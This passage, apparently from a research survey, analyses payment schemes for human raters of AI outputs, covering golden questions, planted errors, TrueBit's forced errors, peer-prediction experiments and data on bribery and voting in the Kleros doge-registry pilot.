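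The paper's alternative, self-consistency monitoring, needs no expert. The company shows a rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two choices match. Raters who choose at random match half the time, and careful raters with stable tastes should match nearly always. The paper's main calculations of the method's value to a company use a 99 percent match rate for careful raters. Real raters may be much less stable, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a rate of only 68 percent.

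A more serious problem is that the model assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or who copies a chatbot that always gives the same verdict, will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated. Both would score higher than a careful colleague. Checking self-consistency can therefore help a company find people who click at random, but a bonus for it would encourage raters to adopt a fixed rule and stop reading.

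### Choosing golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) still compare raters' answers with known answers, but they select the questions using two criteria.

The questions must have answers that careful people agree on. If careful people would split evenly over a question, a wrong answer is no evidence of whether the rater took care. Under the formulas in *How Humans Help LLMs*, for raters who answer 90 percent of items carefully, one question that all careful people answer the same way provides about as much information as 200 expert-checked comparisons on which people split 70 to 30.

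The golden questions must also look like the rest of the work. Otherwise, raters can work hard on them and coast through everything else. A line such as "Please select the first option" has a certain answer, but anyone who reads it can see that it is a test. (The researchers compared such questions with better-disguised ones in a trial with 90 people on Prolific.)

To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then select the comparisons where it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions matched the human labels for over 90 percent of the most confident tenth of comparisons. They suggest that experts then remove any doubtful comparisons. A set should contain a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can attack a system that uses a very small set.

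If test questions are chosen because an AI is confident of the answers, a chatbot will probably also get them right, so a rater who copies a chatbot would pass. The clearest comparisons are also likely to be ones a person can decide at a glance, so a rater who skims might pass too. The test would still catch random clicking.

### Why longer tests help so slowly

Suppose raters earn a bonus if they get at least 90 percent of the golden questions right. A rater who answers 90 percent of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest is right 95 percent of the time, and passes a test of 100 golden questions about 99 percent of the time. With 1,000 golden questions, luck matters less, so the rater can answer only 84 percent of items carefully and still pass about 99 percent of the time.

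The company can respond by raising the pass mark, but careful raters will then fail more often. Both papers assume that raters dislike risk, so they want extra pay for the chance of failing despite good work. If raters kept their effort fixed, this chance would shrink exponentially as the test got longer. Because they adjust their effort to the pass mark, the company's loss compared with seeing their effort directly shrinks only in proportion to

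1 / √(n log n),

where n is the number of questions.

Paying in proportion to the score works better than a pass-or-fail bonus. Every golden question then changes the rater's pay by the same amount, and there is no pass mark that raters could reach with less effort. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no payment rule can make it shrink faster. If these rates held exactly for small tests, going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about two fifths under a pass-or-fail bonus. A company that already uses golden questions could benefit from replacing one large bonus with a small payment for each correct answer.

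### When the AI is nearly always right

Many raters now start from an AI's suggested answer and correct any errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* models this arrangement. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the rater chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. In the paper's running example, this effort catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the rater e²/2. If costs are in dollars and the company wants raters to catch half of the errors, then e = 0.5 and the effort costs the rater 12.5 cents per task.

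If the company pays R for each correct answer, the rater's expected gain is

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises the rater's expected pay at the rate Rp and their cost at the rate e. The rater stops adding effort when these rates are equal, so the company must pay R = e/p.

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 |
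| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 |

The effort is worth the same 12.5 cents in every row. Pay rises because the company also pays for the answers the AI got right without help. This is the k/(1 − q) problem from the models of registry voting, since a rater who accepts every suggestion is right with probability q = 1 − p. Comparing raters' answers with ground truth instead of with one another doesn't remove the problem.

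The paper proves that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. It also proves that under any rule that never pays less for more correct answers, average pay must grow without limit as p falls, though perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if raters don't mind risk.

The proof of the general result requires a single payment rule to motivate raters at every possible error rate. A company can instead change its rule as its AI improves, which greatly reduces the cost. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the company pays an $82 bonus for a batch of 100 answers only if all of them are correct. The rater's best choice is again to catch half of the errors. The rater then earns the bonus 61 percent of the time, so the company pays an average of 50 cents per task instead of $49.75. At an error rate of 0.1 percent,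 a batch of 1,000 with a bonus of about $824 would work at the same average cost per task.

This rule isn't very practical, because a rater who misses a single error is paid nothing and the company must be able to recognise an error in any of the 100 answers. The company could instead require a perfect score on 100 golden questions scattered among 2,000 tasks. It would still pay an average of 50 cents per task, but the rater would have to finish all 2,000 tasks for a 61 percent chance of being paid about $1,640.

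### Does the result cover pay for agreement?

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* also applies its result to rules that pay raters for agreeing with one another, on the grounds that such pay depends only on whether the rater is correct and on outside randomness from the other raters' behaviour. This reasoning holds if the other raters' mistakes are unrelated to this rater's, but it fails if they all see the same AI suggestion, because two raters who miss the same AI error agree with each other even though both are wrong.

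Suppose two raters give yes-or-no answers, and the first catches half of the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong, the second rater has a 50% chance of matching the first, whether or not they correct the answer. Extra effort doesn't make a match more likely, so no bonus for agreement, however large, can get both raters to catch half of the errors. If the first rater catches fewer than half, correcting an error makes a match less likely.

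With the same effort costs, agreement pay can support an equilibrium in which both raters catch every error, but only if the bonus is at least 1/p, or $100 at an error rate of 1 percent. If neither rater makes an effort, they agree on every item and always collect the bonus. The paper's proof therefore doesn't cover raters who share an AI assistant, but its negative conclusion about agreement pay is justified. For these raters, agreement pay works even worse than pay for correct answers.

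### What fines would change

The paper assumes that payments are never negative. Allowing fines changes the result even when the company pays for each answer separately. Suppose the company pays a fixed wage and charges a fine F for each error the rater misses. The expected fine per task is F × p × (1 − e), so extra effort saves the rater Fp per unit. The rater chooses e = 0.5 when F = 0.5/p, which is $50 at an error rate of 1 percent.

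The amount is the same as the pay per correct answer, but now it is rarely paid. An error gets past the rater in one task out of 200, so the expected loss is 25 cents per task. A wage of 37.5 cents covers this and the cost of effort. The company gets back an average of 25 cents in fines, so its net cost is 12.5 cents per task. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that if raters don't mind risk and payments can go in either direction, a company needs to cover only the cost of their effort and what they could earn elsewhere.

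But the rater has to risk $50 on a task, which is 400 times the 12.5 cents' worth of effort the task takes. After 200 tasks, a rater who worked exactly as hard as the company wanted would have earned $75 in wages. More than a quarter of such raters would have missed at least two errors by then and would owe the company money. If the error rate fell to 0.1 percent, the fine would have to be $500. Many raters couldn't pay it, and the legal obstacles to taking deposits from workers would probably apply to fines too.

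The company must also detect every error that gets through, but a company that could do that by itself would have little need for raters. If the company found only one error in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

### Planted errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes adding errors on purpose as a remedy. On a randomly chosen share ρ of tasks, the company shows the rater an AI answer it knows is wrong and pays a bonus b if the rater corrects the answer. Raters know ρ but not which tasks contain the planted errors. Under the same effort costs, they choose effort e = ρ × b, which doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate.

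If the company plants errors in 5 percent of tasks and pays $10 for each one that a rater corrects, the rater catches half of them. The expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = 25 cents per task, whether the AI is wrong in one task in ten or one in a million. The company also has to prepare the errors, and it learns nothing new from the tasks that contain them. The paper's experiments use simulated raters who respond to the bonus much as its model predicts, so they can't show whether real people would respond this way.

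In the model, a rater can only correct an AI answer or leave it alone, and never makes a correct answer wrong. This leaves out an easy way to cheat on yes-or-no questions, which is to reverse every answer without reading it. A rater who did this would correct every planted error and earn 50 cents per task, twice as much as a careful rater. To prevent this, the company could choose another 5 percent of tasks where it knows the AI is right and deduct $10 whenever a rater changes the answer. Reversing every answer would then earn nothing on average, and the deductions would not affect careful raters.

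Planted errors also have to be hard to recognise without doing the work. The company can create them by altering an AI's answer, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave traces. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that earlier raters corrected, which look natural, but the company needs a supply of them. The paper suggests mixing the two.

How carefully a rater checks a task depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. If raters can sometimes tell which tasks have planted errors, so that an ordinary task seems only four fifths as likely to contain one as it otherwise would, they catch 40 percent of the errors in ordinary tasks instead of 50. If they can always tell, they have no reason to check ordinary tasks. Planted errors can be easier to correct than real ones, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading. For example, a wrong date in a long report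 takes seconds to fix, but the rater has to check the dates first.

### TrueBit's forced errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner had the same idea several years earlier when they designed TrueBit for the Ethereum blockchain (*A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, 2017). TrueBit lets people pay strangers to run large computations. One person, the solver, submits a result, and anyone may act as a verifier and challenge it.

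TrueBit forces the solver to submit a wrong result about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to verifiers who catch it, so that verifiers keep checking even when real errors are rare. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000.

TrueBit has no operator who could keep the forced errors secret, so it relies on cryptography. The solver first commits to both a right and a wrong result, and a random number then determines which one to present. Nobody can predict this number in advance, and only the solver can compute it at that stage. Verifiers find out whether an error was forced only after the time for challenges has passed. If they challenge a forced error, the solver has to reveal the right result, so the customer still gets it.

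Solvers and verifiers must both put down deposits. Otherwise, one person could play both roles, submit a wrong result and collect the jackpot for challenging it. A company that plants its own errors has a similar weakness, since an employee who knows where the errors are could tell the raters.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that verifying a computation would cost customers an extra 500 to 5,000 percent of the computation's cost, partly because verifiers may want more pay if rewards are rare. Raters probably would too. With one planted error per thousand tasks, the bonus in the earlier example would have to be $500. A rater who caught half of the errors would then have a 61 percent chance of finishing 1,000 tasks without any bonus. At a rate of 5 percent, the same rater would correct about 25 planted errors and earn about $250. Average pay is the same at both rates, so a company should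 plant errors fairly often if they are cheap to make.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the forced errors and jackpots with several solvers who must each submit a result, because verifiers can skip the work by staying silent. This helps with a large computation, where a guess will almost never match the right result. It would help much less with yes-or-no ratings, where a guess often matches and a copied answer nearly always does.

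### Tasks that nobody can check

TrueBit can settle any dispute about the result of a computation. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one small step, and Ethereum's computers redo that step. No such procedure exists for a long research report or a piece of legal advice. Golden questions for this kind of work have to come from the part that experts can already judge with confidence, and a rater who does well on that part may still do badly on the rest.

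Planted errors can be used somewhat more widely, because the company only has to know that one passage is wrong. For example, it can verify one figure in a report and then change it, even if nobody has checked the report's overall argument. But it can plant only mistakes that somebody knows how to make, and its collection of past AI mistakes contains only those that somebody noticed. If the AI also makes subtler mistakes, raters who read just closely enough to find the planted ones will miss them. Those raters would still score highly on the planted errors, and the company would have no way to tell how many other mistakes they missed.

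## Experiments with paid participants

In the models, people work out what pays best and then do it. But some real participants refuse to lie for money, some work carefully for a flat fee, and some can't understand a complicated payment rule. Experiments can show which of the predicted problems matter in practice. However, few have used work that resembles rating AI outputs, and two of the most detailed experiments used tasks that took almost no effort.

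### A majority reward when everyone can see the truth

*Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024) tested majority voting on a question that anyone could answer at a glance. In a laboratory, 120 Chapman University students took part in eight sessions of 15, each with three sets of 16 trials. The students couldn't talk to one another. In each trial, everyone saw the same picture of one side of a coin and privately reported heads or tails, and the majority's report became the official result.

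1. In the first set, a student earned $6 for reporting with the majority in all 16 trials and $1 otherwise. Nobody gained if the group got the coin wrong.
2. In the second set, each student received a label, heads or tails, and saw how many others had each label. A student earned $6 if the official result matched the label and $1 if it didn't, regardless of what that student had reported. One trial, drawn at random at the end, counted for pay.
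3. The third set kept the labels but paid $5 for a matching result and $1 otherwise. It also paid an extra $1 for reporting with the majority, which makes it a test of the majority reward.

In half of the sessions, the researchers split the students into groups of three for the second and third sets.

In the first set, the majority reported the coin correctly in every trial, and 98 of the 120 students did so all 16 times. They would have earned just as much if they had all reported the wrong side, so the truth was the focal point here, as Buterin expected.

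The labels changed this. In half of the trials in the second and third sets, most or all of the group had labels that didn't match the coin and so stood to gain from a false result. The table shows how often the majority reported the truth.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Most gain from the truth, no majority reward | 97% | 100% |
| Most gain from the truth, majority reward | 100% | 100% |
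| Most gain from a lie, no majority reward | 27% | 16% |
| Most gain from a lie, majority reward | 13% | 0% |

Group size made no significant difference. Across both sizes, when most students gained from a lie, the truth won in 25 percent of trials without the majority reward and 11 percent with it.

The extra dollar for siding with the majority mainly affected students whose label differed from that of most of their group. Among those whose label matched the coin, who stood to gain from the truth, the share of false reports rose from 11 percent without the dollar to 53 percent with it. They were unlikely to get the result they wanted, so many took the dollar instead. Students in the majority hardly changed their behaviour, since about 80 percent of their reports were already false when they stood to gain from lying.

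This mattered most in groups of three with mixed labels. If one of the two students in the majority refused to lie, the third student could make the truth win by also reporting honestly. The truth won in 34 percent of these trials without the majority reward, but in only 14 percent with the reward, which gave the third student a reason to switch.

The same dollar reward for agreeing with the majority made some students more honest. When most of the group gained from the truth, students with the opposite label lied in 62 percent of their reports without the reward and 16 percent with it. The reward pushed people towards whatever they expected the majority to report, whether or not it was true.

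Every session ran the three sets in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change. But practice alone wouldn't easily explain why minority students lied more in one kind of trial and less in the other. The gain from a favourable result also fell from $5 in the second set to $4 in the third, which should have made lying slightly less attractive to the majority.

Some students did avoid false reports because they disliked lying. When everyone in a group had the same label, they reported it almost every time if it was true and about 82 percent of the time if it was false. But only seven of the 120 students made no false reports during the session, too few to keep reports truthful in most groups.

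Registry voters can easily be in the position of the students with labels, for example if they own a business that competes with an applicant. Most raters don't care which answer wins, so they are closer to the first set, where paying people to agree produced honest reports. But the students could see the coin without any work, so the experiment can't show whether a majority reward would get raters to read a long answer before judging it.

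### Peer prediction on Halloween

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports what it describes as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule. Nearly 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played the role of children collecting sweets on Halloween. Alice Gao later co-wrote an argument for using spot checks instead of peer prediction.

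The children visit one of two houses, each equally likely. One gives out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what the others claim. The sweet represents a rater's private impression, because it is a clue to what the others probably received.

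The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. They earned $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round. The researchers tried four peer prediction rules:

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended with everyone honest |
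|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, with M&M's paying more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's, a few on gummy bears | About 5% at most |
| Match one other player, with equal pay for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, with a better reward for breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a fixed split, about 11% on near-random claims | None |
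| Four players, with very low pay for unanimous claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The second rule simply pays a player $1.50 for agreeing with one other player, picked at random, and 10 cents otherwise. If the others are honest, an honest player earns 98 cents on average and one who always claims gummy bears earns 87 cents, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if everyone always claims gummy bears, they all earn $1.50. More than a third of the groups ended up doing this, although the players had no way to talk. Gummy bears made up 55 percent of the sweets, and players wrote in the exit survey that they had deliberately coordinated on them once they realised they were more common. Ordinary people can therefore find the models' "always reject" equilibrium within 20 rounds.

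The last two rules were meant to prevent this by making unanimous claims less attractive. They stopped most groups from settling on a single answer but didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded. Under the fourth, about a quarter were always claiming M&M's by the end.

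The researchers also had 411 people play alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two thirds of them reported their sweets honestly throughout the game, compared with 15 to 20 percent of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice for people on flat pay, while the payment tables prompted the others to look for a better strategy.

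The comparison may exaggerate the harm done by peer prediction. Besides being paid differently, the flat-pay group had no partners and saw nobody else's claims. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either sweet, and avoided words such as "lying". Most importantly, an honest claim took no more work than a false one. If identifying the sweet had taken ten minutes, some of the people on flat pay might have guessed.

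The experiment also didn't include the multi-task rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh or Shnayder and colleagues, under which always giving the same answer earns nothing. It is good evidence against paying a fixed group of raters for matching answers while also showing them one another's answers, but weaker evidence against peer prediction in general.

### More favourable results

*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* lists three experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction, and this one, in which they colluded. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe one of the three, an anonymous survey that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. More of them admitted to such practices under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. Nobody could check the answers, but people seldom have a reason to confess to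 something they haven't done, so the extra admissions were probably honest.

The psychologists had much less opportunity to collude than the Halloween players, who played with the same people in every round and could learn their habits. A company can make its rating more like the psychologists' survey by hiding raters' answers from one another and changing whose answers are compared. Gao, Mao and colleagues similarly suggest forming new random groups in every round of future experiments.

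Another of the three, *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014), measured accuracy directly. It addressed mistakes that many workers share, which a company can't remove by collecting more answers and taking the majority. It tested a bonus called the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on an unexpected answer than on an expected one. In the experiments, the bonus corrected shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent. The typical gain may have been smaller, but the result shows that comparing workers only with one another can sometimes produce better answers as well as more agreement.

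Raters of AI outputs may share a bias towards long or confident answers. Unlike a majority reward, a bonus that pays more for unexpected agreement gives a rater who notices the problem some reason to report it, as long as another rater is likely to notice it too.

### Comparing pay schemes on one rating task

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared ways of motivating online workers to do content analysis, which means answering set questions about material they have looked at. This task is closer to rating AI outputs than reporting a coin or a sweet is, because workers can get an answer wrong through carelessness.

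Most of the schemes in the experiment had little effect on the quality of the work. The exceptions offered money and asked workers to think about how other workers would answer. According to Gao, Mao and colleagues, one of the financial schemes gave workers a description of the Bayesian truth serum.

Thinking about other workers helped, perhaps because it made people read the material again or worry that someone would compare their answers. Neither explanation depends on the exact payment formula. If worry about comparison was the reason, a company could get much of the benefit by telling raters that it compares their answers, without making most of their pay depend on the result.

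The wording might matter, though, because a rater who asks "What would another careful reader see here?" has a reason to look again, while one who asks "What will most people click?" has a reason to guess. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, thinking about peers was associated with better answers, but the Halloween players used what they knew about their peers to avoid reporting what they saw. They had nothing to gain from a second look at their sweet, so thinking about others could only change what they claimed.

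Accuracy also varied considerably with the difficulty of the task, and workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every scheme. A company that compares two pay schemes therefore has to assign raters and items to them at random. If it tried a new bonus on a different team, it could easily mistake a difference between the teams for an effect of the bonus.

### Bonuses for checking an AI's work

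The largest of these trials of pay for checking AI suggestions found no clear benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) hired 2,784 people through Prolific to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten suggestions, and the researchers controlled which ones were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether people could earn a bonus for good performance.

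Beck and colleagues predicted before the trial that the bonus would discourage mental shortcuts and raise accuracy. The bonus had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often people corrected the AI, missed its errors or changed its correct suggestions. Roughly 1,400 people worked under each form of pay, so a large effect would very likely have shown up. The bonus could still have a small effect, or one that appears only after hours of repetitive work.

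Having to correct errors made a clearer difference. People who had to do so engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. If a company pays 30 cents per item, reading takes a minute, and a correction takes another 30 seconds, a rater who accepts every suggestion after reading it earns $18 an hour, while one who corrects every item earns $12. Requiring corrections therefore gives raters a financial reason to prefer one answer, much as the labels did for Camera and colleagues' students.

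A company could remove this reason by paying for the extra half-minute or by sending flagged items to someone else for correction. Either would probably be a better first step than an accuracy bonus, which would have to be worth more to raters than the time they save by accepting the suggestion. The company could also ask raters to do the same amount of work for either answer, such as pointing to the place in the table that supports their verdict.

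The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught errors more reliably, while people who favoured automation relied too heavily on the suggestions. As in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, who did the work seems to have mattered more than most changes to pay.

This trial had known answers, which makes its result stronger evidence against the majority reward. If a bonus for good performance doesn't reliably improve how people check AI suggestions, a bonus for agreeing with other raters is unlikely to do better, especially when all the raters see the same suggestion.

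Beck and colleagues also describe the earlier evidence on pay as mixed. Some studies found that pay for performance increased engagement, and others found no effect. Higher flat payments didn't consistently improve label quality. The effect of pay seems to depend on the type of task.

### Golden questions on Prolific

Liu and colleagues tested their method of choosing golden questions with 90 people on Prolific. Each person read nine prompts with two AI answers apiece and chose the safer answer to each. Two of the nine were golden questions. The researchers promised a bonus of half the base payment to anyone who got both right, and told people that the golden questions looked like the others.

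For 45 people, this was true. The other 45 got the same two prompts with a note saying that they were attention checks and which answer to choose. The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the other seven questions.

| | Passed both golden questions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Labelled attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between good and weaker raters was 11.1 percentage points on the disguised questions and 7.0 on the labelled ones. These gaps differ by less than a third of one question per person, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

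The labelled checks may also have been an unfair comparison. In the version the researchers printed, one check told people to choose the plainly more harmful of two answers, so someone who missed the note but judged the answers properly would have failed. The disguised questions tested the same skill as the rest of the work, which is a good reason to prefer them even if this trial can't show how much better they are.

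Both groups could earn the bonus, so the trial also can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. It was probably too small to be people's main reason for working carefully. Someone who clicked at random would have passed both questions a quarter of the time and earned 1.125 times the base payment on average. A careful rater who got each question right 92 percent of the time would have passed both about 85 percent of the time and earned about 1.42 times the base payment on average. If careful reading took twice as long, clicking at random would have paid about 60 percent more per minute. Yet even the people who failed the golden questions got more than 80 percent of the others right, so most of them can't have been clicking at random.

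The researchers had chosen the seven other questions for their fairly clear answers, so people may not have needed to read very carefully to do well. Harder questions would give raters more to gain from skimming and so test the bonus better.

Spot checks have a longer record in teaching. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that peer grading with spot checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years in a large class. But the students were working for marks and presumably had to face the same teaching assistants again, while a rater on Prolific may never work for the same researcher twice.

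### Pay schemes that researchers use without testing

Many studies of people working with AI include a bonus, but few can show what effect it had. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies that described their pay combined a base payment with a bonus, and most of the rest paid only a base amount. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose.

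*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked people on Prolific for subjective judgments about fairness in algorithms and used peer scoring to award some of the bonuses. The researchers paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants who scored highest under a simplified Bayesian truth serum. For questions that needed a number instead of a choice, they paid $5 to the 10% who wrote the most detailed and persuasive reasons.

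The honesty bonus cost an average of only 50 cents per person, so a company can afford peer scoring in a survey. But the study didn't test whether the bonus made people more honest. A prize for the top tenth also changes the incentive. Prelec's proof is about a person's average score, while someone competing for a prize may do better with an unusual answer that has a small chance of scoring very highly.

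The bonus for written reasons has a different weakness. It rewards visible effort, but a chatbot can now write detailed and persuasive reasons for either answer in seconds. A company that used this bonus today would have to find a way to reward raters for the quality of their judgment and not just the prose.

### Effort, honesty and flat pay

A payment scheme can change how hard people work or only what they report. In two of the experiments, participants already knew the true answer, so the experiments could measure only changes in what people reported.

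| Experiment | Did a good answer take work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and colleagues | No | The majority reward moved reports towards the expected majority, true or false. |
| Gao, Mao and colleagues | No | Peer prediction led to less honest reporting than flat pay. |
| Faltings and colleagues | Yes | A peer truth serum reduced shared bias and improved accuracy. |
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes | Most schemes did little. Money combined with thinking about peers improved accuracy. |
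| Beck and colleagues | Yes | A performance bonus made no consistent difference. |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Golden questions helped to identify weaker raters. Everyone could earn the bonus, so its effect is unknown. |

Even where accuracy improved, people may not have worked harder. They may have put in the same effort but become more willing to report answers they expected to be unpopular. A better experiment would record accuracy, the time spent on each item, and whether people opened the sources.

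Flat pay did better in these experiments than the models predict, perhaps because on these websites it usually comes with other incentives. Gao, Mao and colleagues admitted only people with more than 100 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent. They also observed that workers associate misbehaviour with rejection or punishment, so the fear of losing future work may have kept flat-paid workers honest.

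This makes flat pay with occasional checks a sensible starting point for a company, but it may not keep working under every condition. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked ten suggestions each, and those in Liu and colleagues' experiment judged nine pairs each. Someone who rates AI answers for 30 hours a week has more time to get bored, discover shortcuts and learn how rarely anyone checks.

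Nobody appears to have tested a registry's token on raters. The labels in Camera and colleagues' experiment gave students a stake in one result, whereas a token is supposed to give its owner a stake in the accuracy of the whole list. None of these experiments let raters earn a bounty by challenging one another's labels, either.

A company could test the effect of ownership without issuing a token. In some teams, raters could split a bonus pool equally, with the pool growing with the accuracy of all the team's labels, as experts later measure it. In other teams, the company could pay raters a flat fee equal to the average bonus share. If the models are right, the shared pool should improve accuracy in a team of four and make almost no difference in a team of 400.

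## Records of working registries and token-voted disputes

Voters in a working system risk their own money, sometimes for months, and may have outside reasons to want a particular result. Blockchains keep their votes public, so anyone can count how often voters agreed and how many tokens the largest holders controlled. Counting correct votes is much harder, because the outcome of the vote is usually the only official answer.

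### A registry of dog pictures

In July 2018, Kleros, a blockchain court that pays jurors for siding with the final ruling, tested its incentives on a registry of "doges", pictures of the Shiba Inu dog from an internet meme. It reported the results in a series of posts, beginning with *Doges on Trial* (2018), and later in a handbook, *Dispute Revolution*.

Anyone could submit a picture with a deposit of 0.06 ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth $13 to $16. The picture joined the list if nobody challenged it for 24 hours. A challenger had to match the deposit, and a small panel of randomly drawn jurors then voted on whether the picture showed a doge. A successful challenger gained 0.03 ether and an unsuccessful one lost 0.06, so a challenger needed a two-in-three chance of winning to break even, as in Goldin's design with an even split. A case could go through five appeals. To attract entries,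 Kleros divided cryptocurrency among the people whose pictures were accepted, and it offered a prize for getting a cat onto the list.

By 23 October, people had submitted 1,035 pictures, and challengers had disputed 135 of them. Jurors had cast 905 votes, 70 percent of them "not doge". They were unanimous in 155 of 189 voting sessions, counting each appeal as a separate session. Kleros took the 70 percent as a sign that challengers could predict how jurors would vote and picked cases they were likely to win.

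Only 49 addresses ever deposited tokens to serve as jurors in the court, and the median session had 18.5 of them. The largest depositor held 32 percent of the deposited tokens in the median session and more than 46 percent in a quarter of sessions. Anyone with a majority of the deposited tokens could have won nearly any case by appealing it often enough.

### Would a lazy bot have made money?

In *Doges on Trial Part 3*, Kleros calculated what would have happened to a bot that voted "not doge" every time without looking. The calculation gives the bot one extra vote in each case and assumes that this vote never changes the result. Jurors on the losing side forfeit a deposit, which the winners share. With three other jurors, the bot's results are as follows:

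| Other jurors' votes | What the bot gains or loses |
|---|---|
| 3 "not doge", 0 "doge" | Nothing |
| 2 "not doge", 1 "doge" | Gains a third of a deposit |
| 1 "not doge", 2 "doge" | Loses one deposit |
| 0 "not doge", 3 "doge" | Loses one deposit |

Over the disputes up to the end of October, numbered up to 148, the bot would have had a net loss of 48.9 deposits, compared with 78.3 for a bot that always voted "doge".

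This result comes from unanimous votes. When all the jurors agreed on "not doge", the bot was right but earned nothing, because nobody had forfeited a deposit. When they all agreed on "doge", it lost a whole deposit. Even in a 2–1 case, it needed three wins to cover one loss.

The total also implies that the bot was on the losing side at least 49 times, since each loss cost one deposit. About a third of the disputes must therefore have ended in a ruling of "doge", so "not doge" was a fairly poor guess. Challengers therefore won at most about two thirds of the time, and as a group they can hardly have done better than break even.

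The calculation leaves out the fee that jurors receive for voting. Jurors received 9.05 ether for 905 votes, or 0.01 ether per vote, which suggests that the losing voters were paid too. With one vote in each of about 150 cases, the bot would have collected 1.5 ether in fees. It would have made money overall if a deposit was worth less than about 0.03 ether, or three times the fee.

However, a juror who looked at the pictures would have collected the same fees. If this juror always sided with the majority, they would have ended up at least 48.9 deposits ahead of the bot, for a second or two of work per picture. This is evidence in favour of slashing, but it depends on the work being easy and the bot's guess being poor.

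AI ratings are often the other way round. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are fine, the other raters are careful and unanimous, and a rater earns $2 per vote and loses $10 for being in the minority. A rater who always voted "fine" would earn $200 in fees and lose $50. Reading carefully would save that $50, or 50 cents per answer, which wouldn't be worthwhile if each answer took several minutes to check.

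Kleros also tested only one bot, among jurors who mostly looked at the pictures. If two of the three jurors had been bots, they would have outvoted the third and taken that juror's deposit whenever the picture was a doge. The calculation supports the claim that honest voting can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't test whether a court could get stuck in an equilibrium where jurors vote without looking.

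Jurors in the pilot could also have avoided work by copying earlier votes, because there was no commit-reveal voting and each vote was visible as soon as it was cast. Kleros looked for copying in 26 split rounds. If late voters were copying, few of them should have voted for the losing side after the other side had its majority. Eleven did, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so there was no clear sign of copying. But this was a weak test, because a juror who copied an earlier majority would often have made the round unanimous and so removed it from the sample.

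### Bribes that most jurors refused

Some submitters wrote offers on their pictures, promising jurors part of the prize. Few jurors accepted, perhaps because they had no reason to trust an anonymous stranger to pay.

Other attackers used a cleverer bribe, known as a p + epsilon attack, and put the money into a blockchain program that would pay out automatically. Suppose jurors earn $10 for siding with the majority, and a briber who wants "doge" to win promises $11 to anyone who votes "doge" and loses. A juror who votes "doge" then gets $10 if the others do too, and $11 if they vote "not doge", when joining them would pay only $10. "Doge" pays more either way, so every juror should vote for it. It then wins, and the briber owes nothing.

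Attackers tried to bribe jurors in seven disputes. Jurors chose the bribed answer in only 33 of the 163 votes where a bribe was definitely on offer. One of these cases went through all five appeals, and the last panel rejected the bribed answer by 98 votes to 24. In another, the bribed answer won the first two rounds but lost 14–0 on appeal to a third panel, which was not offered a bribe.

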